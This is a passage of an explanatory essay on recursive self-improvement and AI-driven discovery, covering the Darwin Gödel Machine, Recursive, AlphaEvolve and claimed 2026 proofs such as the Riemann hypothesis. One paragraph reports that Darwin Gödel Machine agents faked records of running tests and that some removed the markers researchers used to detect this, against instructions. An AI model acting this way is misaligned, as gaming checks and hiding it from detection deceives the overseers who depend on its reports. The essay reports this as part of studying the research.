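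The original Darwin Gödel Machine had median scores of zero in paper review and robotics. When people rewrote its fixed instructions to suit each field, it scored 59.0% in paper review and 0.348 in robotics. The hyperagents' lead over this customized version was not statistically significant, so their main advantage was that they did not need people to rewrite instructions for each field.

In their most interesting experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether meta agents had learned a general ability to make improvements. They took hyperagents evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents, and let each one edit task agents for 50 rounds in a new field, mathematics grading. The original meta agent produced a median score of zero. The evolved ones produced 63.0%, or 62.0% when they had to start from the original task agent. Moving only the evolved task agent, without its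 meta agent, improved the score by just 10 points, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

Some of what the meta agents had learned is visible in their code. They had built a tracker that recorded each generation's scores and showed whether they were improving. They also wrote in one note that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Keeping such records is useful in almost any field, which probably explains why the habit carried over.

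The advantage shrank when the search ran longer. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could also keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64.0% and those without it reached 61.0%, and again the difference was not significant. Experience gave the hyperagents a head start, but there is little evidence that it led to a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The models, tasks and tests stayed fixed throughout, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments.

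### Automating AI research

A stronger result came in June 2026 from Recursive, a company that Clune co-founded with the AI researcher Richard Socher and others. Its system proposes an idea for improving AI, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports records on three benchmarks:

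| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 small programs for graphics processors | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On SOL-ExecBench, a score of 1 means performance at the hardware's estimated limit. The gains, though they look small, improved on strong earlier results. Several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked on the first benchmark, and people had set 83 successive records on the second.

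These experiments go further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in that they change how a language model learns. One successful change gave the small model tables of recent word fragments in pairs and threes, which let it use the immediate context with little computation. But the model doing the research was improving a different model. In a talk also titled *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can recognise its own shortcomings and update every part of itself, including its training.

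It is also hard to tell how inventive the system was. In another test, it started from a much more basic program and still beat the community's best result, but Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may already have learned many of the techniques in training. The AI company Prime Intellect ran similar experiments on the NanoGPT task without internet access and found that no run produced a fundamentally new method. But models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the rest, which again suggests that much of the progress comes from the language model inside the system.

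### Is this the fastest path?

When Recursive launched publicly in May 2026, it called recursively self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. In July it agreed to spend $410 million on computing from Amazon. Socher said in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026) that the system's advantage over human researchers "will compound".

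Whether self-improvement compounds depends on two opposing trends. Each improvement may make the system better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements also run out. Suppose that the first round gains one point and that each round makes the system 5% more productive. If improvements also become 5% harder to find each round, progress is steady, and if they become only 3% harder, it speeds up. If they become 10% harder, the system keeps improving, but each round gains about 4.5% less than the one before, and the total can never exceed 22 points. Recursive's records show that its system can make progress where people had already found many improvements. They don't show which trend is stronger or how this path compares with any other.

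Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, raises two further doubts in the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026). The first is that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, whereas a truly self-improving system could be told only to develop a superintelligence and work out the smaller tasks itself. The second is verification, which he calls "the real gap". If an AI cannot tell whether its new version is better, the loop may stop after one round. Yang was about to join OpenAI, which is itself pursuing recursive self-improvement, so he had no obvious reason to play down its prospects.

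The record so far supports him on both points. According to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026), the kind of open-ended system that Recursive's founders work on pursues "goals set by the researchers". Recursive chose its benchmarks partly because they have clear measures, quick feedback and evaluators that it could protect against cheating, so people had largely solved the verification problem before the search began.

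The Tokyo company Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent sometimes wrote a fake record of having run its tests, then later took the record as proof that its code worked. The researchers created a score for avoiding this and asked the system to improve it. Some agents fixed the problem, but others removed the markers the researchers used to detect it, despite instructions not to. One of these agents got a perfect score.

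The same difficulty arose in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules.

Clune is more optimistic. He told Schlak in July 2026 that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining. He put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He compares the field to image generation about ten years ago, when the results were poor but about to become astonishing. The comparison is weakest on the point that worries Yang, because anyone can see at a glance whether a picture looks like a dog, but it may take months to judge whether a new AI system is better at research.

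Clune's numbers are also hard to score without a definition. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with real or simulated bodies, distinguishes self-improvement in general from the strictly recursive kind, in which a change also alters the process that makes further changes. It finds many examples of self-improvement, but few that are strictly recursive. Clune must mean something more demanding than the Darwin Gödel Machine, since he had already built that. If he means a system that meets Socher's definition, 50% within five years is bold, though not absurd given how quickly the underlying models are improving.

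Schmidhuber also expects the barriers to fall, but he thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate the machines that build more robots. For that, factories and mines would have to improve too.

### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Part of Yang's complaint is that people still have to direct the research. *TasteVal* (2026) measured one part of directing research, choosing experiments, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments that the AI designed, and the AI drew conclusions from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the human experts, so it needed less than half as much to get equally good results. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

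This is the best evidence yet that AI can take over some of the judgement in AI research, as well as the programming. When *TasteVal* put its estimates into a forecasting model, the estimated chance that choosing better experiments would alone be enough to cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These figures assume that the trend will continue and that the tasks represent real research at leading companies. The second assumption is doubtful, because the tasks were deliberately easy to verify and gave quick feedback. But the AI model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so it might have done better with an equal budget.

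Models do worse when no quick experiment can settle the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the views of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimated agreement among people was 77%. The two tests used different models and kinds of research, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if Yang is right about verification.

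### More general, or better at programming?

The Darwin Gödel Machine did little to make its agents more general. They became better at programming in several languages and on two kinds of task, which is more than memorising one benchmark but still improvement within a single field. Zhang and colleagues note that the agents are written in Python, which can express any computation, so the system has the potential to build any computable machine. Anyone who writes Python, even a beginner, has the same potential, and the difficulty is in finding the right program.

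Hyperagents come closer to generality. An improvement procedure that developed on paper review and robotics also worked for mathematics grading, so the procedure had become more general, but the agents that did the work had not. The evolved hyperagents scored zero when Zhang and colleagues first gave them the mathematics task. They did not write the mark in the right place, which a person who can review research papers would have done, and they needed 50 rounds of editing and testing against human marks to do well.

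Most of the breadth in these systems comes from the language model, which could already attempt all of these tasks before the evolution began. A better harness lets the model use more of its ability. That can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't give the model new knowledge or lasting skills. Better evidence of growing generality would be a single agent that improved on a wide range of tasks that weren't used to select it, without being further edited for each one. The transfer between SWE-bench and Polyglot is a modest example, but both are programming tests.

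Letting a system retrain its own model could change this, and *HELIX* (2026) proposes a cycle in which the model and the harness develop together. But evolution needs many trials, and trials that involve retraining a model are expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a leading model. Recursive avoids the expense by training small models for a few minutes at a time, but a change that helps a model in its first five minutes of training may do nothing for one that trains for months.

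## Is automated discovery in narrow fields a route to general intelligence?

Automated discovery is the use of AI to find new algorithms, proofs, materials or scientific results with little human guidance. A leading example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses evolutionary search to look for better algorithms in mathematics, computing and engineering, and it has found methods that no person had found before. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar search to improve coding agents. But each search tackles one narrow problem, and researchers disagree about whether many such successes would bring AGI closer.

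### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch had a language model repeatedly rewrite one short function, and kept the versions that scored well. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, when the largest known had 496. A cap set is a collection of points in a special kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can rewrite much longer programs than FunSearch could.

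The descriptions in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* come down to five steps:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, the procedure that scores each solution.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
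4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
5. The best programs go into a database, which supplies the prompts for the next round.

For example, the task might be to assign jobs to machines in a data centre. The starting program might put each job on the first machine with room for it, and the evaluator might replay last month's jobs and measure how much capacity the program wastes. After hundreds or thousands of proposals, the database should contain programs that waste much less.

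Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve avoids building only on its highest-scoring program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to do this. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores lower.

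The person's part takes more work than the list suggests. Google DeepMind reported that it set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead to valid solutions. Both can be true because a first attempt may be quick to set up but reveal that the evaluator was rewarding the wrong thing. For example, if the task is to pack circles into a square, an evaluator that tolerates small rounding errors may reward solutions in which the circles slightly overlap.

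### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products.

Doing more additions can reduce the number of multiplications needed. Complex numbers provide a simpler example. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, which takes four multiplications if each term is calculated separately. Three are enough if one calculates ac, bd and (a + b)(c + d), then subtracts the first two from the third to get ad + bc.

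In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a similar trick for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so Strassen's method needs seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48.

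In any such method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, each of the 48 products is a weighted sum of the first matrix's 16 entries times a weighted sum of the second's. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. Each product therefore involves 48 weights, 16 for each of the two matrices and 16 for the answer, which makes 2,304 in total. These weights have to satisfy 4,096 equations for the answer to be right for every pair of matrices.

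AlphaEvolve started with the skeleton of a program that searches for the weights by gradient descent, and evolved a better version of that program instead of proposing the weights directly. The changes required 15 mutations and affected how the program chose its starting weights, measured error and took each step. Anyone can check the finished weights with algebra.

Saving one multiplication in 49 is a 2% improvement, but it compounds when people apply the method to blocks within blocks. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns takes five levels of blocks, so the new method uses 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. The time this saves on a real computer also depends on the extra additions and on how quickly the machine can move data.

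### From data centres to power grids

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had discovered a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

The faster training came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into pieces, which AlphaEvolve had found, not from the 48-step method. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small case of AI speeding up its own development. Judging from the figures, the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only that much.

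Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement concerned the "kissing number", the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported results from many more fields:

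| Field | Reported result |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Power grids | A neural network found workable solutions to a power-flow problem over 88% of the time, up from 14% |
| Quantum computing | Circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs |
| Data storage | 20% less redundant writing in one of Google's databases |
| Delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient, saving one company over 15,000 km a year |
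| AI training | Twice the speed for one of the payment company Klarna's largest models |

According to the update, AlphaEvolve also found a method for managing a computer's fast temporary memory in two days, after similar work had taken people months. The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked with the system on problems posed by Paul Erdős, said it lets mathematicians quickly test a conjectured inequality for counterexamples.

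A company chose to publish these successes and did not list its failures. When AlphaEvolve came out, the AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that she would take the results "with a grain of salt" until outsiders had tested it. Others have since built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method evidently works outside Google.

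### A general tool that makes narrow programs

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has had a bigger scientific impact than anything in the table, but its developers designed it for that one task, and it can't do unrelated work such as scheduling computing jobs. Mario Krenn, who leads a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, told Scientific American that most of AI's earlier successes in science came from similarly specialized systems, and that AlphaEvolve was the first to make new discoveries with general-purpose language models.

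*The new AI for science is different*, an essay by a climate scientist, compares systems like AlphaFold to trained intuition because they answer a question without showing how they got there. AlphaEvolve instead writes a program that finds the answer, and people can often read that program. Google DeepMind lists readability among the advantages of the scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found.

AlphaEvolve is general in that it can work on a new problem once somebody writes an evaluator for it. But each search produces a narrow program; the one that schedules jobs, for example, cannot find matrix weights. As Google DeepMind describes it, the search changes only the programs, not the Gemini models that edit them, so a successful search does not make Gemini better at the next one.

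### Four views of where this leads

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, holds the most hopeful view. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), he and three colleagues argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment would produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that tries to get as much food as possible has to see, move, remember where it buried its nuts and cope with other squirrels, so nobody needs to train each ability separately. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, added that AI should now learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards such as a person's exam results or heart rate. Their example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more. On this view, narrow discovery could lead to general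 intelligence if the problems and their settings become varied enough. The 2021 paper did not estimate how much experience this would require.

Simon Frieder, a mathematician and AI researcher at Oxford, told Scientific American that AlphaEvolve would probably apply only to the "narrow slice" of tasks that people can turn into problems for code to solve. A program can score an algorithm by counting its multiplications, but nobody has a formula for scoring a new theory of history.

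Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AGI is close, objects instead that "mathematical research" is too broad a category to support conclusions about general intelligence. Adjusting the layout of a web page and inventing a new algorithm are both programming, but success at adjusting layouts is poor evidence of an ability to invent algorithms. He expects AI to make many gains on problems that can be solved by long, laborious algebra. He would be more impressed if AI invented new concepts that mathematicians found interesting and used in their own theories, though he allows that even this might require less general intelligence than it seems to.

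Krenn's remark suggests that this argument has the order backwards, since general models came first and are now making the discoveries. AlphaEvolve offers some evidence for this. In 2022 Google DeepMind built AlphaTensor, a specialised system for matrix multiplication, which improved on Strassen's 4×4 method only for binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, which was not designed for matrices, improved on Strassen's method for complex numbers.

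### Fluids that reach infinite speed

Most of these arguments predate the discoveries of 2026. One of the most disputed of those discoveries concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for proving whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. If it doesn't, the equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's predicted speed grows without limit in a finite time.

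OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an AI system had solved the problem. The system used an unreleased model that had done exceptionally well on OpenAI's benchmarks, "including mathematics", so it was apparently not built only for mathematics. About 10,000 copies of the model worked in parallel, exchanging messages, running code and reading stored web pages. They found the proof after about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

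OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work as well as stating the problem. They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents working on other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

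The system also had earlier human work to build on. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had laid out a way to make a fluid blow up by applying a carefully designed external force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, applied this approach to a frictionless fluid with a lot of help from AI, and OpenAI announced its own result within a day. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI replied in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve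 its models.

OpenAI's proof relies on an external force too. The official statement of the prize problem allows one, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself. "The most important problem is unsolved," the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett. Howlett describes the AI as having exploited a loophole, which is slightly unfair because OpenAI had assigned some of its agents the versions with a force. Three other mathematicians soon proved that the method could never work without a force.

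Silvestre's problem was solved soon afterwards, on 20 November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for a fluid with no external force. They produced the proof with heavy use of AI and checked it in Lean. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that it follows a route experts had expected. The proof constructs an approximate solution by computer, then shows that an exact one exists nearby.

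OpenAI's result therefore still holds, but a stronger one has superseded it. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its evaluation would be "deliberately unhurried".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day in November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on one line. This gives a very precise estimate of how many prime numbers there are below a given size.

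In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a model already available to the public, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra (Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg says this is exactly what he would expect of AI, because the answer was a single counterexample and machines are good at checking large numbers of candidates.

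The next result was harder to dismiss in this way. A member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. According to TechSpot, people contributed mostly encouragement, such as telling Claude to "believe in itself". James Maynard, a leading number theorist, said that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one.

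Alpöge gave Claude substantial mathematical guidance on the full proof, as well as encouragement. He had spent years learning the mathematics he thought the problem might need. By his own account, he saw how to combine two very different ideas in a simplified setting and directed Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then went far beyond him.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the last, but not that the theorem means what people think it means. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) therefore describes four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people ran the code without errors, two tools confirmed that the code proved that exact statement, and several independent programs accepted every step. *Alpöge/Claude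 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports separate checks of all 175,187 files, which found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

### Quantum fields, proteins and an enzyme

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Clay problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

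Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so checking takes longer. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature. This is a real test, but binding to a target is only one of many things a useful drug has to do.

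The evidence is weakest for an enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Its function was still unknown in early October. CNN reported then, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that a team at the University of Copenhagen had shared related unpublished work with Claude. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research there, called Claude's result "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

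| Result | AI system | Human contribution | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an external force | About 10,000 agents using an unreleased OpenAI model | Earlier method, choice of versions, sharing of ideas between groups | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Starting ideas and direction from an expert | Lean, with several independent checking programs |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI's AI | Earlier mathematical work | Computer check and five outside experts |
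| New proteins | General GPT-6 models, helped by specialised ones | Laboratory work | Binding tests, which about 11% of designs passed |
| CRISPR-like enzyme system | About 950 Claude agents | Databases and a disputed amount of guidance | Function unknown in early October |

### General models came first

Krenn's view fits these cases best. Claude and GPT-6 could already write essays, answer legal questions and fix software when they made their discoveries. They did not become general by first solving many narrow problems in mathematics or biology. However, AlphaFold shows that scientific discovery does not always require a general model, and the protein designs relied partly on specialised models.

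Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, goes further than Krenn. In Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), he says that Claude's earlier work on the zeta function showed that it could do "interesting mathematical research" rather than just solve the problems people gave it. He is partly right, because Claude failed at its assigned task but found a different theorem worth proving. But a person had still chosen the subject, as in every case in the table, whereas Bennett's artificial scientist would decide for itself what to investigate.

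The results fit Frieder's prediction less well, though it was about AlphaEvolve, not AI in general. Lean makes the slice he described much wider, because it can check a proof in almost any branch of mathematics. It also plays a different role from AlphaEvolve's evaluator, which must score a slightly better program above a slightly worse one. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so one that is 90% finished fails. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes argument before Astra translated it into Lean, so Lean confirmed the result but did not guide the search. The model and its human supervisors had to judge which ideas were promising.

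Still, Frieder was right that having a good test matters. The mathematical results, which a computer could check, are now beyond reasonable doubt. Laboratory tests of the proteins gave useful but limited results. People still disagree about what the enzyme system does and who found it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts a similar boundary and finds it alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. If so, how far they can speed up AI research depends largely on how much of it has quick and reliable tests. Speeding up a calculation has such tests, but judging which of two safety projects is more promising does not, and models have so far been much worse at that.

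Silver and Sutton's theory is harder to judge. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding them for correct answers to problems with known solutions, and this has made the models much better at mathematics. But the models first learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which probably accounts for most of their breadth. Nobody has produced a system of comparable breadth through reward alone. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned only by playing against itself, became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Silver could fairly reply that a Go board is not a rich environment.

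AlphaEvolve is also a weak test of the theory, because it uses rewards to select programs, not to train Gemini. A better test would be to train a language model further on mathematical proofs alone and see whether it improved at something unrelated, such as running a shop. If it did, narrow discovery could contribute directly to generality. AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution so far is indirect, since it has improved chips and slightly sped up the training of models that were already general.

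### Solving a problem without understanding it

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving such a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

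The Navier–Stokes result was a good example. It answered the official question, but Howlett found that many experts considered the version with an external force unnatural and less interesting. The people who chose the prize problems wanted something similar to what the medallists want. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in September that the problems are "not arbitrary puzzles" and that it hoped for "waves of new human understanding".

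The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the objection even better. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to turn it into a document people could read, and gave up after more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the original proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. The proof is far less readable than AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, and it falls well short of the hope in *The new AI for science is different* that language models would produce explanations as well as answers.

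But mathematicians now have a correct proof to study and are making progress. A version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared five days after the proof's release, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. He has also drafted a 265-page guide in more familiar language with the help of three AI models. The guide still relies on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove in that form, so nobody can yet follow the whole argument from it. Tao expects the proof to take some time to digest, and notes that it helps to have a human author to ask.

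The medallists' objection is about what is good for mathematics, and a system could be generally intelligent and still harm the field. People's inability to follow Claude's proof also doesn't show that Claude lacks understanding. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, worries mainly about the effect on people. He told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risk losing their direct experience of understanding the subject.

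Understanding does matter to Benson-Tilsen's doubts, however. He wanted to see concepts that mathematicians would take from an AI and use in their own theories, and it is hard to use a concept hidden in millions of lines of code. Maynard's comment about "a new real idea" is the best evidence so far that the AI's work contains such a concept. If number theorists begin to use Claude's ideas to prove their own theorems, it will be much harder to argue that AI only does laborious algebra.
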